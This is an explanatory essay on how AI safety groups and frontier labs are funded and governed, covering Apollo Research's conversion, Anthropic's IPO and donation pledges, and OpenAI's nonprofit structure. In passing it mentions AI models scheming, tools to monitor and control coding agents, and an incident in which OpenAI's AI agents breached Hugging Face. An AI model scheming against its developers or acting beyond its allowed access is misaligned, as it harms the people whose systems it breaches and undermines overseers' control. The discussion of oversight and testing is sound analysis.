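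Apollo Research, which MATS counts among the startups its alumni co-founded, tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, including scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. It began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a new group's money and legal affairs. When it announced itself in 2023, it said it might one day become a company, and it told the foundations that funded it the same thing.

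In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said one reason was growing demand for its research and tests, which it doubted a nonprofit could meet at scale. It also expected AI safety to become a large market. A separate team would turn the research into products, beginning with tools that let companies monitor and control AI coding agents. Fifty Years, Elicit's lead investor, also led Apollo's funding round. Apollo said investors had wanted to put in more than it was raising, but it did not say how much it had raised.

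Apollo had an outside firm value the intellectual property and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. It also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him. If the board grows to six, the mission directors will hold only a third of the seats and still won't be able to block a decision on their own. Their presence does make it harder for the other directors to drop the mission quietly.

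Philanthropists would keep funding part of Apollo's research and governance work. The old nonprofit's future was unsettled, although Apollo said the nonprofit's remaining money would go to its original purposes, such as research on scheming. By May 2026, Apollo had a San Francisco office and was hiring for both scheming research and monitoring work, so the product had not replaced the research in those first months.

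Investors and accelerators can also push small groups to become for-profit companies. Luthien, another AI safety nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation to join a startup programme that accepted only for-profits. It complained that grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents, and it was still waiting for the American tax authorities to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible.

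### Mechanize and Epoch AI

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, launched Mechanize without a spin-out deal, together with two former colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, he wrote that the company aimed for "the full automation of all work" and would build the virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data needed to achieve it. In such an environment, an AI model practises a simulated job, such as software engineering, and receives a reward when it does well.

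The company is an ordinary venture-backed startup whose investors include Patrick Collison of the payments firm Stripe and Jeff Dean of Google. Besiroglu's immediate target was office work, but he estimated the company's potential market by adding up everything human workers earn. He argued that full automation would bring enormous economic growth, and that people could live on rents, dividends and welfare payments even if wages fell.

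*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that much of the anger came from people who had supported or relied on Epoch, which had a reputation for careful, independent research on AI's progress and effects. They felt they had backed an institute meant to help society prepare for AI, and that its founder was now trying to speed AI up. One of Epoch's directors wrote sarcastically that a "comms crisis" was just what they had wanted for their birthday, according to the Arab Times.

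Besiroglu was open about his aims, and changing jobs isn't a betrayal. The protest was about what donors' money had paid for. Mechanize's founders had learned at Epoch which tasks AI models could not yet do and how quickly the models were improving, which is useful knowledge for anyone selling training data. They didn't need Epoch's software or data. A charity can charge a company for its intellectual property, as Apollo's did, but it can't charge former employees for what they know. Some critics also wondered whether Epoch's earlier research had been as neutral as it looked. The launch alone doesn't settle that question, since people can measure a trend accurately and still want it to go faster.

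Epoch continued without them. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists its work from the autumn of 2026, including a tracker of AI chip imports by country.

### Selling safety work or giving it away

Other safety groups have stayed nonprofit, and an important reason for those that judge AI companies is to stay independent of them. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that might act against their developers, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, and its findings would be easier to dismiss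 if it had been hoping to sell OpenAI a product.

Apollo's main argument for selling is scale. If thousands of businesses let AI agents write and run their code, they may all need a way to catch agents that misbehave, and no foundation is likely to pay for that. Customers also quickly discover which tools are useless. A group with many customers can survive losing one, whereas a nonprofit with a single large donor may have to close if that donor stops giving.

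The danger of selling depends on what the customer is buying. A business that buys a monitor for its coding agents wants it to find problems, because missed problems will hurt the business. A developer that pays for a test of its own new model has less reason to want problems found, because a bad result could delay the release or frighten buyers. Banks once paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and many of the high ratings turned out to be worthless in the 2008 financial crisis. A tester that wants the next contract may choose milder tests or word a finding more gently, even if it never lies.

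Apollo does both kinds of work, so its separate product team is a sensible precaution. But the two teams share a chief executive and a board, and a frontier developer could buy tools from one team while the other tests its models. Products may also draw attention towards faults customers can see today and away from those Apollo was founded to study, which may appear only in more capable models. Conjecture, which also planned to keep its product work separate from its research, closed after about four years.

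Nonprofits don't escape these pressures entirely. They can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, and a developer can stop cooperating with a tester it dislikes. Outsiders have often received a model only when it was nearly finished. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. It wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees, and to report their conclusions publicly. This would also create work for Apollo, but the argument applies equally to METR. Evaluators working inside a company would learn much more, but they would also have more to lose by displeasing it.

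Donors can also have a financial interest in AI companies. Coefficient Giving's main funders were among the first investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, so OpenAI could question the funding of Redwood's investigation. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies going public. This partly supports Williams's complaint that EA has grown too close to the industry, though a grant from a shareholder is a less direct tie than a contract with the company being tested.

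Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher, moved in the opposite direction, from a company to a nonprofit. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which advocates outside audits of frontier models and is working on standards for those audits. He thinks AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) puts it. Companies pay their own financial auditors, but laws and professional standards limit clients' influence on the results. AI testers have few such rules, so for now their independence depends heavily on who pays them and who gives them access.

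## Who paid for these companies, and who gains from their success?

Donations first funded OpenAI and gave donors no claim on any profit. Anthropic sold shares from the start, at first mostly to people who feared AI and later to the companies that supply its chips and computing power. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon's stake was worth more than the seven co-founders' stakes combined. The co-founders have promised to give away most of their shares. Many of the charities and researchers hoping for that money come from the same communities as Anthropic, and some of them evaluate the company as part of their work.

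### Gifts to OpenAI

OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion it had announced at its launch, although Elon Musk had promised to make up any shortfall. By OpenAI's own account, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million, for a total of roughly $135 million (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). The other donors' share presumably includes the $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI published these numbers in response to Musk's lawsuit, so it had a reason to show how little he had given.

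A donor to a nonprofit gets no shares and, without a special agreement such as Open Philanthropy's board seat, little control. Musk tried and failed to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. After leaving, he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He sued in 2024 as a donor, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned the purpose he had donated to support. He asked the court to stop it from benefiting Microsoft and Sam Altman personally.

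### Bankman-Fried's half-billion dollars

Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. Tallinn and Moskovitz were worried about AI, but their shares could also make them richer. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main grantmaker, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz held his shares himself, not through Open Philanthropy.

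In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million. His companies invested about $500 million of that for a stake of roughly 8%. His shares carried no vote and he got no board seat, so he had less formal influence over Anthropic than Open Philanthropy had gained at OpenAI with $30 million.

His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. A jury later convicted him of stealing customers' money, some of which he had spent on investments, and he received a 25-year sentence. The stake passed to FTX's bankruptcy managers, who had to sell the company's assets to repay the people it owed. They sold the shares in two batches in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what Bankman-Fried had paid. The largest buyer in the first batch was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund.

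FTX's creditors gained from the sale of its 8% stake in Anthropic, while effective altruist charities got nothing from it. The buyers gained much more than the creditors. Later funding rounds would have diluted the stake, but even 1% of Anthropic was worth between $11 billion and $15 billion at the 2026 offer price, depending on how one counts the shares.

### The suppliers take over

By the time FTX failed, the cost of training models was outgrowing what a few rich individuals could pay. Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic around the start of 2023, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

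In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the total raised by then at $141 billion, of which the company still held $131 billion. The rounds led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried made up 0.5% of the total raised. They mattered because Anthropic had no product to sell at the time, but they were too small to build the company it later became.

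Anthropic's largest cost is compute. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for private investors based on the final prospectus, gives the main commitments:

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceXAI (owned by SpaceX) | $120.5 billion at most | Into 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
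| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

Anthropic's commitments total about $900.9 billion, eleven times its yearly revenue at October's pace of $81 billion. The payments are spread over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI less than $45 million, runs SpaceX, which may now collect up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

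Several suppliers are also shareholders, so part of what they invest comes back to them as payment for chips and data centres. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes Broadcom as an extreme case. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money towards the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Such deals make it harder to tell how much independent investors think Anthropic is worth, because a supplier may accept a high share price to win a large order.

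The suppliers' shares carry no vote on general matters. The suppliers get their influence from contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw on their financing, which deliveries trigger a payment and what happens if it falls behind on rent. Zinner points out that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a company can survive an unhappy shareholder more easily than the loss of its computers. Suppliers that have built data centres for Anthropic also depend on it to keep paying.

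### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83 on 18 November, above its announced range of $70 to $78. The shares began trading the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. On 20 November they closed at $88.91.

Some reports put the amount raised at $81 billion and others at nearly $120 billion. The lower figure covers only the shares originally on offer. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and the co-founders received about $2 billion for shares of their own. The higher figure also includes $26 billion that seven chip and cloud companies paid in a private sale at the same price, with Google and Nvidia contributing about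 $10 billion each.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. Not all of this was new support, because $12.5 billion of what Google and the chipmaker AMD paid in November counts toward financing they had already agreed to provide on certain conditions.

The reported valuations differ even more, mainly because people count the shares in two ways. Bercea calculates that 13.22 billion shares existed after the listing, or 18.14 billion on a "fully diluted" basis, which adds stock options and other shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gave the widely quoted figure of $1.5 trillion, which fits the larger count.

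| Date | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| 20 November (close) | $88.91 | $1.18 trillion | $1.61 trillion |

The banks' extra shares add about 1% to the middle column. Market value normally means the value of existing shares, so $1.18 trillion is the better figure for the end of the second day. The fully diluted value is more useful for working out what fraction of the company a share will represent once Anthropic has issued the shares it promised to staff and others. Nolan's first-day figure of $1.76 trillion is fully diluted. She adds that the value later slipped closer to $1 trillion. If that later figure counts only existing shares, the fall was smaller than the difference between the two figures.

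After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the existing shares and Google 13.4%, before counting the banks' extra shares. At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $160 billion and $147 billion. The seven co-founders together had about $140 billion, judging by the value they put on their giving pledge. Amazon and Google, the two largest outside winners, came to Anthropic as suppliers and investors and had no particular tie to effective altruism.

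### What the founders, staff and company have promised

The co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report that KQED republished. That is fourteen times what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed to causes since 2014. The founders would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average.

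Anthropic also matches its employees' donations of shares. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about half the staff take part. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for each donated by newer staff. The article cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the matching shares would add $53 billion.

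In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic itself committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and mentioned workers who lose out to AI as one concern.

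The founders' gifts would come out of their own holdings. The fund and the matching programme give away new shares, which reduces every existing shareholder's portion of the company. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a $2 billion charge for donation matching in the third quarter of 2026. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

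### How a gift of shares changes in value

The fund's 5% comes to about 847 million shares, which were worth $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83. Their value rose to $82.3 billion at the first day's close and fell to $75.3 billion the day after. That $7 billion drop was almost as much as Coefficient Giving has directed in twelve years.

A large rise in the share price would make the fund's shares more valuable and could also bring it more shares. Faisal gives the baseline as the offer price of $83, so the board could first add shares when the price passed $124.50, a 50% rise. At that price the original shares would be worth $105.5 billion. Another 2%, about 339 million shares worth $42.2 billion, would bring the total to $147.6 billion, more than double the fund's value at the offer price. If the price instead fell to half the offer price, the fund would have $35.2 billion, and the announced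 terms include no provision for adding to it.

Even these sums depend on the fund being able to sell at the market price. It holds three-quarters as many shares as Anthropic sold in its public offering, so a quick sale would probably push the price down.

### Which promises bind

The founders' pledge appears to depend on their word, with no public deadline or list of recipients. They also can't carry out most of it yet. Bercea reports that limits on selling most of their shares could last until 18 November 2027. Many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027.

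An employee who has given shares to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, can't take them back. The employee recommends which other charities should get the money but can wait years before doing so, which means the gift may not help anyone for a long time. Pledges that employees haven't yet carried out are less certain than completed gifts.

Anthropic has backed its promise to match staff pledges by setting aside more than 550 million shares for pledges made before the end of September, and it has begun to record the cost.

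The Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify. Anthropic owns it outright and set it up as an ordinary company, which it said would make it easier to switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The law requires a charity to use its assets for charitable purposes, but a company's wholly owned subsidiary has no such duty unless its own rules impose one. Faisal writes that Anthropic had not yet published full details of how it would govern the fund. The further 2% steps are optional, so the directors at the time would decide whether to take them.

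Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones because they believe the technology brings extreme danger and great promise. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending charitable money well is difficult in itself.

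### Judges who share in the profits

Some observers expect nonprofits connected to effective altruism to gain most from Anthropic's new wealth. They include charities for the world's poor and for animals, whose work has little to do with AI. A malaria charity that takes money from an Anthropic employee has much the same conflict of interest as one that takes it from a banker. The conflict is more serious for people who test Anthropic's models, advise governments about them or decide which safety research to fund.

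People whose funding depends partly on Anthropic's value can have a conflict of interest even if they don't take orders from the company. If a safety institute expects gifts from Anthropic's staff, a report that damages the company could offend those donors and reduce the value of the shares they plan to give. A grantmaker whose endowment includes Anthropic shares will have less to spend on every cause if regulators slow the company down. These people may sincerely believe that Anthropic is the best of the AI companies, but neither they nor anyone else can easily tell how much the money has affected that belief.

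Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson. This removes their own financial motive, but the nonprofit still benefits from a high share price, and outsiders can't check whose grants depend on the stake without knowing which nonprofit holds it. This matters more than it would for a donor with other interests, because Coefficient Giving funds much of the field that examines AI companies.

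Nonprofits can reduce the risk by selling donated shares quickly. A later fall in Anthropic's share price then can't shrink the gift, though the nonprofit may still hope for another. Having many donors also helps. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said he did not expect his organisation to be overwhelmingly dominant. But donors who all work for Anthropic are less independent of one another than donors from different industries, because they hold the same shares and many of them probably trust the company.

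The prospect of money has not silenced everyone. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whose new organisation sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Such harsh public criticism is good evidence that money has not corrupted the whole field's judgement. It is weaker evidence about people who depend on grants and have kept quiet, because there is no way to count the reports they decided not to write.

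### The charge of moral cover

Other critics object to the giving itself. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, argues that promising to give away billions doesn't excuse reckless ways of making them. Scharpf, a development economist, also accuses the movement of taking credit for her profession's work. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes before effective altruism existed, and early charity evaluators relied heavily on their findings.

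The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, focuses more on self-deception. She thinks that judging actions by their consequences, as utilitarians do, makes it easy to believe that whatever enriches you also serves the general good. She mentions effective altruists who justified mansions and expensive restaurants as ways to attract other rich donors. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the movement encourages wealthy people to think they know better than everyone else where money should go. In his view, they end up accumulating a fortune and giving part of it to their favourite causes, as the rich have always done.

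Scharpf's point about credit is fair as history, but it isn't an argument against the donations. A charity evaluator that directs money according to economists' evidence is presumably doing what the economists hoped. Shultz's complaint applies to all large private philanthropy, and anyone who accepts it has a reason to support heavier taxes on AI fortunes, whatever the founders believe. But the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many technology donors, told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Gifts this large could save many lives even if the donors' motives were mixed.

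Some evidence also suggests that the promises are more than publicity for the listing. Stock cites Vendrov, who recalled that an Anthropic interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He joined four years before the company went public, when it was far from clear that the shares would be worth much. But he wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer, and a pledge made under that kind of pressure would not be entirely voluntary.

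The charge still stands where it concerns risk. Anthropic warned in its own prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the company makes such a catastrophe more likely, no donation to malaria nets or animal welfare could make up for it, whereas reducing the risk would justify the company even if its founders kept every share. The pledges therefore can't settle whether Anthropic should be building frontier models, and people who admire the generosity still have to judge the company by what it builds and how carefully it builds it.

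## How did OpenAI's nonprofit come to own a company, and could its board control it?

OpenAI set up a company in 2019 because its founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the compute they needed. The nonprofit's directors had full legal control of the company, but when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from staff and Microsoft made them take him back within five days. In 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and removed the limit on investors' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed this on condition that the nonprofit kept certain powers.

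### The cost of bigger experiments

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever sent Elon Musk an update on OpenAI's attempt to master Dota 2, a team video game. He wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Large computer clusters had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, he said, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips on one experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

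A month later Sutskever proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. The expansion would cost at most $12 million in hardware and about half as much to run for a year, which rich donors could cover. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought AGI could be built with "less than $10B in hardware".

OpenAI (2024) published these emails to rebut Musk's lawsuit, and chose them to show that he had wanted a for-profit company too. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is a fuller collection that adds messages from the court case, including some less flattering to the other founders.

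### Who would run the for-profit arm?

By July 2017 Musk, Greg Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form for OpenAI. Brockman sketched a plan in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit maker of AI and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat top players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

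The founders then fell out over control. Musk wanted to be chief executive. According to Shivon Zilis, his go-between, he would not accept less than 50–60% of the shares. He proposed to appoint four directors and have Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the proposed company.

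On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they had been careless. They feared he would keep absolute control once the company got close to AGI, whatever he intended now. They also didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from objecting sooner. Musk answered within minutes that discussions were over, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

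OpenAI is right that Musk objected more to losing control than to making a profit. But the emails also support part of his complaint. After the quarrel, the others told him through Zilis that they would continue as a nonprofit, and within eighteen months they had set up a company.

Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's representative on the board, preferred the nonprofit. Zilis told Musk that Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not committed to anything. Musk heard this third-hand, so the details may be wrong. Even $100 million would have covered only 1% of a $10 billion hardware bill.

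OpenAI then looked for other ways to raise money. It considered selling a cryptocurrency, but members of its safety team worried about the consequences and Musk refused to support the idea. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "the moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool and that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit. In the same email he reported an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Musk left the board the next month, after failing to persuade the others to join Tesla.

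### The capped-profit company, step by step

By March 2018, Altman was considering a deal in which four or five large companies would invest and could earn at most fifty times their money. A year later, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, whose first investors could earn at most one hundred times their money.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money or work in return for a claim on the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Most of OpenAI's staff, around 100 people, now worked for the partnership.

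The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, whose first duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter. This 2018 statement of principles committed OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone and to helping a careful rival that was about to build AGI first. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules mattered from the start because Reid Hoffman sat on the board and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

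The cap limited what each investor could earn. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could get back at most 100 times that, or $1 billion. If the stake earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $4 billion, but if it earned $900 million, the investor would keep all of it. The nonprofit would therefore gain from the cap only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history.

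OpenAI said it expected lower caps for later investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months afterwards, outside the first round, and OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap, according to Fortune (2019).

The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk was more candid than the published one. The draft said that OpenAI had failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit, and that its leaders had feared an ordinary for-profit company would mean giving up the mission. The published version said instead that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

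Some observers doubted that the limits would last. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that a cap of 100 times wouldn't later become 1,000 times. By 2023 OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 1,000 times in the thirteenth year.

The cap also turned out to be easier to reach than it looked. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, its first investors would have reached the cap at a valuation of $300 billion, ignoring dilution from later rounds. OpenAI reached that valuation in 2025. The nonprofit's claim on returns above the cap was becoming valuable at about the time OpenAI sought to replace it.

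### Five days in November 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit had six directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by then but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The four had a majority only because three other directors, Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd, had left earlier that year without being replaced, reducing the board from nine members to six.

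The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples, so staff, investors and reporters guessed at the reasons. Meanwhile, Altman's supporters had the weekend to organise.

Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board made the decision because Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied. By her account, the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one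 another. The memo drew largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

A law firm hired by OpenAI reviewed the affair, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and his conduct did not require dismissal. The summary is partly compatible with Toner's examples, since directors can lose trust in an executive who misinforms them about safety even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous.

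### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own, and Microsoft told OpenAI's staff it had jobs for them too.

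More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had broad rights to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company with the people who left. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

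Employees had reasons besides money to sign the letter. Some admired Altman, some thought the directors had wrecked the company without giving a reason, and anyone who refused to sign would have stood out. But Microsoft's offer made their threat to quit believable, because they could leave without giving up their work or pay.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their vote. They could have refused to take him back, but they would then have governed a company with hardly any staff. OpenAI had created the capped-profit company to pay for computers and to attract employees with startup-like shares. By 2023 the board could not run the company without the supplier of those computers and the employees who held those shares.

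### Was it an effective altruist coup?

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of OpenAI's first investors, blamed the dismissal on the directors' faith in effective altruism, and many others in Silicon Valley agreed.

Two of the four directors had close ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. McCauley had been a trustee of the umbrella charity for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. According to press reports, the board also asked Dario Amodei, who had his own history in effective altruism, over the same weekend whether he would lead OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic. He declined.

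But Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes. They needed D'Angelo and Sutskever, neither of whom belonged to the movement, and Sutskever had supplied much of the case against Altman. The evidence against Altman came from senior staff who had worked closely with him. No known evidence shows an EA organisation planning the dismissal. If this was a coup, it was also badly planned, because the directors had no public case ready and had not secured the support of staff or Microsoft.

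Effective altruism probably had a less dramatic effect. Toner and McCauley took seriously the kind of oversight that Open Philanthropy had wanted from its board seat. Directors who saw OpenAI mainly as a business might have tolerated a successful chief executive who kept things from them. Both women were off the board within a week, which was a serious loss for people who had hoped to influence the company through it.

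### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) argued that a successful for-profit company would make the nonprofit stronger and better funded. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, this first plan would have made the company a typical public benefit corporation and the nonprofit a separate charity with no formal role in AI safety. The charity would have been rich but would no longer have overseen the company.

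Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started a review that October. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's oversight, but it still told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

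OpenAI completed the revised conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

| | Capped-profit company (2019) | PBC (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board governs the company | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | Unlimited |
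| What the nonprofit receives | Returns above the caps | 26% of the shares at closing, and perhaps more later |
| Directors' duty | The Charter comes before profit | The mission alone counts in safety and security decisions |

The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion.

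Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, presented the change as a gain for the charity. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), he wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrived, and announced that it would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If the company does fairly well, the Foundation is better off, because under the old caps it might never have received anything. If AGI makes the company extremely valuable, the Foundation has given up a great deal. For example, if a first-round investor's $10 million stake grew to $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received $2 billion of that under the original cap. Now the investor would keep it all, and the Foundation would gain only through its own shares. The caps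 were designed for that kind of success, which OpenAI said in 2019 would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

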